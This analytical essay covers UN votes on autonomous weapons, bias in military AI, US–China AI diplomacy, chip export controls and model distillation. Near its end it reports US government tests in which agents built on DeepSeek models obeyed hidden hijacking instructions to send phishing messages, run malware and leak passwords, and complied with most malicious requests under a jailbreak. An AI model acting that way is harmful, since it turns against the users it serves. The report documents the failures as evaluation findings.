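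Russia voted against all three resolutions on autonomous weapons, repeating the arguments it had made in Geneva. Ukraine abstained in 2024, although a yes vote would have set it apart from Russia. It had reason to be cautious, since its army relied on drones against a larger enemy and was looking for ways to keep them working when Russia jammed their radio links. Ukraine did not abstain in 2025, and it did not explain its vote. The 2025 text asked for less than the 2024 one, which may have made it easier for Ukraine to accept.

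India and Pakistan come closest to the expected pattern, although they were on the same side in 2025. Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. India preferred to keep discussion of these weapons in the CCW, where it could block a treaty, and in 2023 it voted against the Assembly's first resolution on them. In 2025 its delegate asked for a balance between "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". India has the larger economy, defence budget and software industry, so it would probably lose more from a ban.

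Pakistan reasons the same way about other weapons. In the same session it opposed a reference to earlier plans for a treaty banning the production of material for nuclear bombs. Pakistan said the treaty would preserve the imbalance between states because it would leave existing stocks alone. Its delegate added that the treaty's main supporters were a few states that would lose nothing by it. Pakistan also abstained in the vote on landmines, calling them "an integral part of Pakistan's defense" along borders without natural obstacles. India abstained as well and said it would need effective alternatives before giving them up.

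Pakistan thus favours banning a weapon in which its rival is likely to lead, and resists limits on weapons it relies on. A state seeking advantage would do this, but so would one that feared its neighbour's future weapons. The date of Pakistan's first call for a ban, 2013, points to another motive, because American drones were still carrying out strikes in the country. People piloted those drones remotely, but the strikes could have given the government reason to oppose machines that chose their own targets, even if it wasn't thinking about India.

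Pakistan has also used the Assembly less than its position might suggest. It was not a co-sponsor in 2024 or 2025, according to lists published by Stop Killer Robots. This may be partly because it prefers the CCW. It told the committee in 2025 that the CCW was the best place to deal with cluster munitions.

### What a yes vote leaves out

The resolutions are not binding, and their sponsors weakened them to win votes. The 2024 text set up two days of talks in New York, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The talks took place in May 2025, and 96 states attended. The 2025 text only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without saying where or when. India switched to voting yes as the text became milder, while the United States switched to voting no.

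A better measure of support for a treaty is the number of governments that have asked for negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September 2026, less than half of the 164 that had voted for the Assembly's resolution nine months earlier. Some of the others may support a treaty without having said so, but advocates who cite the Assembly's totals as support for a treaty are counting some governments that oppose one.

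Votes on individual paragraphs help show what states disagree about. In 2025, delegations voted separately on 11 paragraphs of the autonomous-weapons resolution. In the plenary, the paragraph listing the dangers of these weapons passed by 149 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. A paragraph asking CCW members to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations" passed by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions. Even the states that opposed the resolution did not vote against its account of the risks, but there was more opposition to the paragraph on what governments should do about them.

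Russia abstained on the list of dangers, at least in the committee, because it thought the sponsors had left out the benefits. The United States said its main concerns were the paragraph on negotiations and one other. It also didn't want the Assembly to return to the subject in 2026, before anyone knew the outcome of the CCW's review conference. It said it wanted that conference to reach consensus. A year later American diplomats helped to weaken the texts in Geneva, which makes it harder to believe that the United States voted as it did only to protect the CCW's work.

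Votes on single paragraphs can also mislead, because fewer delegations take part in them. The whole resolution received 26 more yes votes than its paragraph on negotiations, but 20 fewer states voted on the paragraph, which had only seven more abstentions and one fewer no vote. It would be wrong to count all 26 as governments with doubts about negotiations.

Some votes reflect ties between governments more than opinions about AI. Belarus told the committee that it supported every draft in that part of the agenda from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Burundi voted against all three AI resolutions in the 2025 plenary without explaining why, and it has no known stake in advanced military AI. A small delegation may be following an ally, returning a favour or carrying out an instruction that has little to do with the text.

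When a resolution is certain to pass with about 160 votes, one more yes doesn't change the outcome or commit the voter to anything, so a government can vote yes to please campaigners at home or partners abroad. Voting no in a small minority is more awkward. In 2025 the United States voted no alongside Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, after voting yes in the two previous years. It presumably expected some criticism from its allies and accepted it, so its no is better evidence of a firm position than most of the yes votes.

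### Measuring agreement between two states

Political scientists often turn votes like these into an agreement score. In a simple version, two states get 1 point for each resolution on which they vote the same way, half a point if only one abstains, and 0 if one votes yes and the other no. Their score is the average across resolutions. The table applies this method to the 2025 plenary votes on autonomous weapons and military AI, and counts a state as voting yes if it was not listed as voting no or abstaining.

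| Pair | Autonomous weapons | Military AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| India and Pakistan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Israel and Iran | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| United States and China | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| United States and Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this measure the United States agreed completely with Russia and not at all with Britain. The score reflects some real agreement, since Washington and Moscow also resisted binding rules together in Geneva in 2026. It also shows how abruptly the United States moved. In 2024 the United States voted yes on both subjects and Russia voted no, so their score was 0. A year later the score was 1 because the United States had switched both votes to match Russia's, which had not changed.

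But the score doesn't reflect governments' reasons for their votes, and on military AI the two governments gave nearly opposite ones. India and Pakistan also score 1, although India prefers guidelines and Pakistan has asked for a ban since 2013. Because there are so few resolutions, the score also depends heavily on which ones are included. Adding the vote on nuclear command, where Britain and the United States both voted no, raises their score from 0 to one third.

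Even with a larger sample, votes would be hard to compare across years. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten studied Assembly votes from 1946 to 2012 in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017). They showed that agreement scores can change because the Assembly is voting on different questions, even if no government has changed its mind. To compare years, their method relies on resolutions that come back with the same content. The AI resolutions do not yet serve this purpose well. The text on autonomous weapons asked for a report in 2023, set up talks in 2024 and merely encouraged them in 2025, so a state that voted yes every time was agreeing to something different each year.

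## Bias, discrimination and unequal access as diplomatic arguments

Many governments with little chance of leading in AI have two complaints about it that the recorded votes barely reflect. They fear that military systems will make more mistakes about their people than about others, and they resent that a few countries and companies control the technology. Diplomats use the word "discrimination" for both complaints, meaning unequal treatment of people or of states. The United States, China and Russia have each used these complaints.

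### What a biased classifier does

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army uses software to identify fighters in drone video, and that the software analyzes footage of 10,000 civilians from each of two ethnic groups. It wrongly flags 100 civilians in group A (1%) and 400 in group B (4%). The average error rate is 2.5%, so a test that reported only the average would hide that civilians in group B are four times as likely as those in group A to be wrongly flagged.

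An alarm about someone in group B is also less likely to be right. If each group also includes 50 real fighters and the software finds them all, a third of the people it flags in group A are fighters (50 of 150), but only a ninth of those in group B (50 of 450). An officer who trusts every alarm equally will make most of the resulting mistakes about group B, and an autonomous weapon could attack without any officer checking the alarm.

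A common cause is training data with too few examples of group B. In *Whitepaper on algorithmic bias in (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, written for the campaign group Encode Justice, Colijn and Podar (2024) define bias more broadly, as any flaw that makes a system's estimate differ from the true value. Diplomats usually mean the gap between groups, but closing that gap does not necessarily protect anyone. If the army retuned the software so that it wrongly flagged 4% of each group, the gap would disappear but false alarms would rise from 500 to 800. Better data that lowered group B's rate to 1% would cut them to 200.

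In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Campaigners cite the study in Reaching Critical Will's *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI*. Armies publish very little about the error rates of their targeting software, so outsiders do not know how much those rates differ between groups of people in war. Such differences probably matter much less for a weapon that targets warships than for one that targets men with rifles.

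### How bias entered the Geneva drafts

In March 2024 ten states, including Austria, Canada, Costa Rica and Mexico, gave the GGE a working paper on bias in autonomous weapons. Colijn and Podar noted that by September the group's draft mentioned both bias in data sets and automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), an InterAgency Institute study partly funded by Stop Killer Robots, examined the 2024 transcripts and identified deadlocks over how to put rules on bias into practice.

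Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias". The draft did not specify the measures or an acceptable error rate. By September 2026 the paragraph covered AI models as well as data sets.

Campaigners used bias to argue for a prohibition. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) listed it, along with the loss of human dignity, among the reasons to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots made a similar case in September, mentioning sexism, racism and ableism. Bias alone is a weak basis for a ban if engineers can correct it, but the case is stronger if they cannot, for example because an army has no good data on the people it will meet in its next war. Mexico argued more modestly that, because of possible bias, tests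 should reproduce the unpredictability of real combat.

Ukraine asked the Group of Governmental Experts to replace "should" with "must" in its text, according to a United Nations transcript. It argued that reducing bias is one of the precautions the law already requires in an attack. Because Ukraine's army depends on drones, the request is stronger evidence of concern about bias than the same request from a state without drones, although the text would not have been binding.

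The United States objected most. On 2 September 2026 its delegate told the group that the paragraphs on bias were not tied to the use of the weapons and were "not related to IHL" (international humanitarian law), according to the UN transcript. The delegate proposed limiting them to bias that may make a weapon more likely to select and attack civilians or civilian objects.

This version would cover the hypothetical classifier, because its 400 false alarms in group B endanger civilians. It would also give an army no reason to close the gap by making more mistakes about group A. But it would not cover a weapon that was worse at recognising surrender among one group of soldiers, because soldiers are not civilians. The claim that bias has nothing to do with humanitarian law is hard to defend, since the American rewording itself connected the two. The objection makes more sense as a complaint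 that the drafters had not explained the connection.

Pakistan and Ireland were willing to state this explicitly. Switzerland was also open to doing so, but noted that such measures might be useful for more than legal compliance. On 3 September the delegates also discussed a new qualifier, "as feasible", which Britain and Switzerland feared would weaken the text. The United States wanted no qualifier at all, and Britain agreed, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair removed the phrase, which made the recommendation's wording slightly stricter, and set the paragraphs aside for further work.

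### The American campaign against "ideological bias"

Since 2025 the US government has also campaigned against what it calls ideological bias in AI. Three days after returning to office, President Trump signed an order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Vice President JD Vance repeated the message at a summit in Paris that February, where the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that China did sign.

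In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order treated "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts answers. A supplier that broke the contract's neutrality rules could have to pay for its model's removal. Agencies could make exceptions for national security systems.

The complaint had some basis. In February 2024 Google paused its image generator's ability to depict people after it drew historical figures, including German soldiers from 1943, with implausible ethnicities. But political neutrality is harder to test for than targeting errors, because people disagree about what a neutral answer on immigration would be, whereas a person the classifier flags either is a fighter or is not.

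American officials have used the same idea against Chinese products. In September 2025 a government testing centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models. China's 2023 rules for public chatbots do require them to uphold "core socialist values", and the same article requires developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief or sex. Both governments set political conditions for AI, but China's rules apply to services for the general public, while the American order applies only to what federal agencies buy.

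In Geneva the American delegate gave legal reasons for narrowing the paragraph on bias and did not mention the campaign at home. The proposed wording addresses wrongful attacks and leaves out social discrimination, which fits the campaign but would also suit a government that only wanted a tighter legal text.

### Unequal access between states

In October 2023 China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles. China said all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposed technological monopolies, exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, and "unilateral coercive measures". It was plainly referring to American export controls, which had cut Chinese companies off from the best chips a year earlier.

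In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" at a Shanghai conference attended by many delegates from developing countries, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. He had a point about concentration, since a few companies build nearly all of the leading models. But most of those companies are American or Chinese, and China has itself restricted exports of gallium and germanium.

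China's initiative also opposed ethnic discrimination in AI. The New York Times had reported in 2019 that Chinese police were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Testing for unequal error rates would not address this, because such software discriminates more effectively as it becomes more accurate.

China has used the monopoly argument less in the Geneva weapons talks. In its November 2025 paper, China asked for equal participation by all states and more aid from richer ones, and mentioned its own yearly donations to help developing countries attend. It did not mention monopoly or algorithmic bias. Complaints about access to chips and models are more obviously useful in debates about development, where they put pressure on the United States.

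Russia's complaint is more about values. In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that Western models were often biased and ignored Russian culture, and that a foreign monopoly in the field was unacceptable. Pomozova and Litvak, the two Moscow academics who advised Russia to form "ethical coalitions", similarly think that Western discussion of AI ethics often turns into ideology, and that the pursuit of diversity "excludes a diversity of values". They also argue that adjusting data for positive discrimination will make AI produce false information, which is close to what the White House says about "woke" models.

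Part of the Russian charge is sound, because models trained mostly on English text tend to know less about other languages and cultures. The charge is less convincing as an account of Western dominance, because European AI rules place heavy burdens on American companies and Washington's own campaign rejects much of the ethics that Moscow calls Western. Pomozova and Litvak also expect whichever countries lead in AI to set ethical standards in their own interest, and this would be as true of Russia and China as of any other country.

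### Two resolutions without a vote

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions, one led by the United States and the other by China. Both were non-binding and did not deal with military AI, and no state asked for a vote on either.

| | American-led resolution | Chinese-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Building AI capacity in developing countries |
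| Co-sponsors | More than 120, including China | More than 140 |
| Use of "discrimination" | States should guard against biased and discriminatory systems | States should promote a "non-discriminatory business environment" |

The American resolution was the UN General Assembly's first on AI. China co-sponsored it, and it brought the Biden administration's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" into UN usage. It also asked states to help developing countries gain access to AI, but let each state decide how much and what kind of help to give.

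China got credit for a resolution that dealt mainly with developing countries' demands. It also got the clause on business, which demanded little of China and could be quoted against American export controls. On the day of adoption, its ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for supporting the resolution and said that American restrictions were at odds with an inclusive business environment. The American mission said it had worked to have the text reaffirm human rights and safe AI. Under the earlier model, China's support for the business clause is weak evidence of concern for poorer countries, because the clause puts most of the burden on the United States.

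Developing states obtained recognition of the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, but they did not obtain a fund or any right to chips or models. They gained more from the competition between the United States and China. In September 2024 the United States and eight technology companies announced more than $100 million for AI projects in developing countries, and China announced a plan for training courses and joint research. That December China and Zambia set up a group of countries at the UN to promote such assistance. The American effort depended on an administration that left office four months after announcing it. The next administration closed the main American aid agency in 2025 and rejected UN governance of AI.

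### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Li had used his warning about monopoly to propose an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies in November 2025. By June 2026 China was "stepping up preparations", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

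On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. It is not part of the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states among the founders. Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos also signed. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam joined two weeks later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

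Xi called the organisation China's answer to the Global South (developing countries). According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), its aim is beneficial, safe and fair AI. Guterres told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". This is an argument for wider participation, but only 38 of the UN's 193 members have joined the organisation so far.

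WAICO had 38 members by November. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China would push ahead with getting the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation with the Global South, according to Xinhua. WAICO had a headquarters by then, but little record by which to judge it.

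The most concrete offer at the new organisation's launch was 5,000 training places for developing countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), an article from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions the places alongside the organisation. Shared equally among some 130 developing countries, they would come to fewer than 40 each, which could still matter to a ministry with a handful of AI specialists. China would gain too, since people who train on Chinese systems are more likely to buy them. Caixin Global sees the organisation as part of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure.

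### Who raised these complaints first

China's AI diplomacy takes up a demand for access to technology that developing countries were making long before China led in any of it. This history is one reason not to treat complaints about bias and access as mostly great-power propaganda. In 1974 developing countries persuaded the UN General Assembly to adopt a declaration on a "New International Economic Order", which included the transfer of technology to poorer states. They then spent years negotiating a UN code of conduct on technology transfer, but the talks failed in the 1980s because they could not agree with the industrialised countries.

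In Geneva, the ten states behind the 2024 working paper on bias did not include the United States, China or Russia. In 2026, Mozambique and Peru, neither a contender for leadership in military AI, supported keeping the paragraphs on bias. A country that builds no targeting software has no control over the training data, so it has good reason to worry about whether other countries' software will recognise its civilians.

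These governments also have interests that are not humanitarian. Türkiye, which exports armed drones, accepted the paragraphs on bias but stated for the record that the text should not discourage AI that can withstand jamming. The United Arab Emirates supported sharing information about legal reviews of weapons, as long as states could protect commercial and security secrets. India accepted the language on bias but resisted a requirement that weapons be explainable and traceable.

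Smaller states do not simply follow whichever power takes up their complaint. In March 2026 a group of African states joined the call in Geneva for negotiations based on the GGE's draft (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Brazil helped found WAICO in July, but in October it and six other countries proposed treaty negotiations, which Russia, another founder, blocked. Pakistan also signed China's agreement in July, but in September it defended requirements for predictability and traceability that Russia would not accept without clearer definitions.

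## Safety and security as reasons to withhold technology from a rival

China tells developing countries that American export controls are an attempt at monopoly, while the United States describes them as a security measure. Both descriptions can be accurate. A government restricts a technology to prevent a stated harm, such as a rival army using AI, criminals misusing it or a poorly tested model going wrong. The restriction also slows the rival's companies, because the same chips can train models for an army or a bank.

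A government's choices can help show whether a control is meant to protect against harm or to hold back a competitor. A control that fits its stated harm restricts the dangerous uses and leaves most harmless ones alone. It also covers friendly countries that pose the same risk. A criminal in Lisbon can misuse a model as easily as one in Shenzhen, so a control against criminal misuse should apply in both cities, whereas a control against the Chinese army has little reason to apply in Lisbon. A government that thinks a technology is dangerous should also hesitate to hand it over in a trade deal.

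Such evidence is rarely conclusive. A broad control may be the only kind officials can enforce, and a government may give up one security measure to get another it values more.

### American controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. The Commerce Department said China was using such chips for weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips.

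American officials have always openly counted slower Chinese progress as a security benefit. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" in its mission statement, printed under a press release (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rules since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier models, civilian as well as military.

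The argument for such a broad control is that sellers cannot tell how a chip will be used. American inspectors cannot see what a data centre in Guizhou is training, and a private Chinese company can pass its work to the army, so a control limited to military buyers would be easy to evade. But a broad control also blocks chips for medical research and for testing whether models are safe. It matches the harm it is meant to prevent only if that harm is China having highly capable AI at all.

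The Trump administration's bargaining over chip exports is harder to reconcile with the security argument for restricting them. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It reversed that decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a deal on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. That December Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, in return for a 25% share.

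A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. Officials also argued that sales would serve a strategic purpose by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be right, but it conflicts with the reason for the original controls, which was that the same chips would strengthen China dangerously. To reconcile the two arguments, officials would need to explain which effect is larger.

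In January, the government published licence conditions for these sales that address both security and American supply (Federal Register, 2026). An outside laboratory must test every shipment to confirm what the chips can do. The applicant must also list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and the buyer must screen its customers. To protect American supply, the exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and it may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of the product as it ships to customers in the United States.

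Under this cap, China can buy at most one chip for every two sold to American buyers, so the permitted number rises whenever Americans buy more. This makes more sense if the danger depends on how far China is behind than if a certain quantity of chips is dangerous in itself.

Both governments have also traded away controls they had justified on national security grounds. In September 2025 the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already on its lists. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. In November the United States suspended its rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended its new controls and agreed to license exports of gallium and germanium to American users, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

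Rare earths go into missiles and fighter aircraft, so the United States may have given up one kind of security to gain another. China may have judged that the Affiliates Rule threatened it more than losing its own controls would. Still, neither government can have thought its own measure was indispensable.

### Renting chips abroad

Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed an American licence to buy advanced chips wherever it operates, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But it could still rent time on chips owned by someone else, for example in a Malaysian data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals.

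According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips calculate and at what precision, which is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of similar processing power to train the model it released in December 2024, so the threshold is well below what a frontier developer needs. A small Chinese customer can still rent a few chips, unless the data centre's other Chinese customers push the total over the limit.

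The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of what it does with the chips, so a Chinese video game maker counts towards the threshold but an American start-up writing malware does not. The rule therefore fits a policy of denying computing power to Chinese developers far better than it fits a fear of misuse. BIS claims only that the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions, so the case for the rule depends on the case for those restrictions.

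The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The exemption has a security justification, since American authorities can more easily inspect and punish an American company, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

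The rule abolished an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A January 2025 rule had created the category, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said that earlier rule was meant to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors". Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and strip out its safeguards, so controlling weights addresses misuse more directly than controlling chips. The government had already stopped enforcing the earlier rule in May 2025, but dropping the control on weights while tightening access to chips still suggests that this administration cares more about keeping China behind than about preventing misuse in general.

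The US administration has taken misuse seriously at least once. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction. The restriction applied to Canadian and Chinese users alike, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to slow China.

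BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, which is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury secretary led the trade talks with Beijing in 2025, so the rule may be partly a bargaining chip, but the National Security Council's role suggests a security motive. The bargaining explanation will be more plausible if Washington relaxes the rule in return for something unrelated to AI.

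### China's draft list of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine. The commerce ministry said the AI controls would prevent "misuse and abuse" and keep AI under human control. Xinhua reported that the ministry was especially worried about software that writes and alters malicious code by itself, which non-state groups could obtain.

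The fit between this danger and the list varies a good deal from item to item.

| Technology or route | Treatment in the draft | Does it fit a fear of misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | Yes |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted | Yes, though defenders need it too |
| Core technology of models trained on sensitive national data | Prohibited | Loosely; it fits a wish for secrecy better |
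| Models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or certain world-leading capabilities | Restricted | Partly, because size is a rough guide to danger |
| Use of a restricted model through a website or app | Not covered | Poorly, though the provider can cut off a user |
| Open-source release of AI technology | Automatic licence | No, because nobody can recall a released model |
| Large production lines for polysilicon, a material for solar panels | Restricted | No |

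A single list can serve several purposes, and the ministry did not claim that solar panels were a danger to humanity. But it said, in a longer question-and-answer text that 凤凰网 carried, that it would remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced. This policy makes sense mainly if the aim is to protect a lead, since a dangerous technology such as malicious software can still do harm after a better version appears. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, stated this aim openly, saying that the list should prevent "the outflow of core technologies".

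China's exceptions favour its allies, as the American ones do. Xinhua reported that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, including Russia and Iran, would get easier terms for technology they need for training, sharing and joint rule-making. If the worry is that non-state groups will obtain dangerous software, membership of a Chinese-led organisation is not an obvious safeguard.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that Beijing describes the revision as routine and "not directed at any specific country". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, links it to the competition with Washington. The list would probably do little to slow the leading American laboratories, which are ahead and do not depend on Chinese models. It would do more to stop foreign companies from acquiring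 Chinese know-how. According to the official announcement by China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026), exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies, including when a foreign owner takes control of the Chinese company that holds them.

So far the effect on Chinese companies has been mild. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand and that most AI technology will remain free to export. If the final list is that narrow, China will have gained oversight and a bargaining tool with little harm to its own industry.

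### Accusations of copying

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, which means sending a model large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks its terms of service.

A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably trained on the answers of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. DeepSeek has said that it did not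 deliberately train on OpenAI's answers, although the web pages it collected contained some of them.

When Anthropic accused others of copying its models through distillation, it warned that the copies would lack the safeguards that stop the originals from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It then argued that the copying strengthened the case for restricting access to chips, because distillation on this scale also requires them.

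The safety point is plausible, because a developer who copies a model for its programming skill has no reason to copy its refusals and must add safeguards separately. But the same danger arises when any developer, including an American one, releases a model without adequate safeguards, and users can also remove the safeguards from open American models. A policy aimed at this danger would therefore set requirements for every powerful open model, however it was trained. Targeting only Chinese distillation protects American companies' investment, which is a legitimate but commercial interest.

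Outsiders also cannot easily check the accusation. Most of the evidence consists of account records that only the companies hold, and the companies compete with the developers they accuse. Their own conduct exposes them to a charge of hypocrisy, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The accusation could still be true, but an independent inspection of the records would be better evidence than another statement from either side.

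### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has also tested Chinese models and published the results. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department like BIS, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, using the published weights.

One set of tests measured hijacking, in which an AI agent doing an ordinary task, such as handling email, follows hidden instructions to do something harmful. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as the American ones. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and gave away passwords. Another set used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. The DeepSeek model complied with 94%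 of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These weaknesses are real, and they matter most to the people who use DeepSeek, many of them in China. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests, so people can check the figures without trusting the Commerce Department. However, the figures are for models from 2025 and are weak evidence about Chinese models released since.

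The choice of tests reflected other interests. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration had told CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, so the evaluation also counted misleading political narratives. CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, a comparison unrelated to safety. Lutnick concluded that relying on "foreign AI" was dangerous, but CAISI had not tested any French, Korean or other allied models.

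China has also cited security to warn customers off an American product. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, which helped domestic chipmakers. Nvidia denied that the chip had back doors. The regulator did not publish test results, so outsiders had much less evidence to assess than they had with CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek.

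### The rival as a reason for less safety at home

People can also cite a rival as a reason to take more risk with their own country's technology. They argue that if China will not wait, American developers and the American military cannot wait either. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that such claims are weakening safety standards that survived the Cold War. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

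Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the formal study of risk, separated the job of engineers from that of society. Engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, and society decides through its elected representatives how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in daily life. The United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union at the time, and Starr supported nuclear weapons, but he did not treat the race as a reason to skip society's decision about acceptable risk.

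Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has set such a limit for AI, so the companies have in effect been setting their own. They think the companies also use the terms of safety engineering without the substance behind them. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific place. Engineers must meet a set failure rate. At the strictest of four common levels, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, once in ten. An AI company's claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" doesn't specify a use, a place or a failure rate.

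They argue that rushing to stay ahead of China could backfire. Armies that adopt commercial models take on new weaknesses, because an enemy can tamper with the training data or the supply chain. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who wrote that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". If the weaknesses go unfixed, China would be able to exploit them.

The argument is strongest on vocabulary and on who makes the decisions, and weaker on cause. Khlaaf and Myers West document people invoking China while loosening standards, but a government might loosen them anyway to save money or please companies. In 2025 they also doubted that AI had proved much use to armies. That doubt has dated quickly, because American forces relied heavily on a chatbot to find targets in the war with Iran. Heavy use doesn't show that the chatbot was reliable, though, and they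 were worried about heavy use of unreliable systems.

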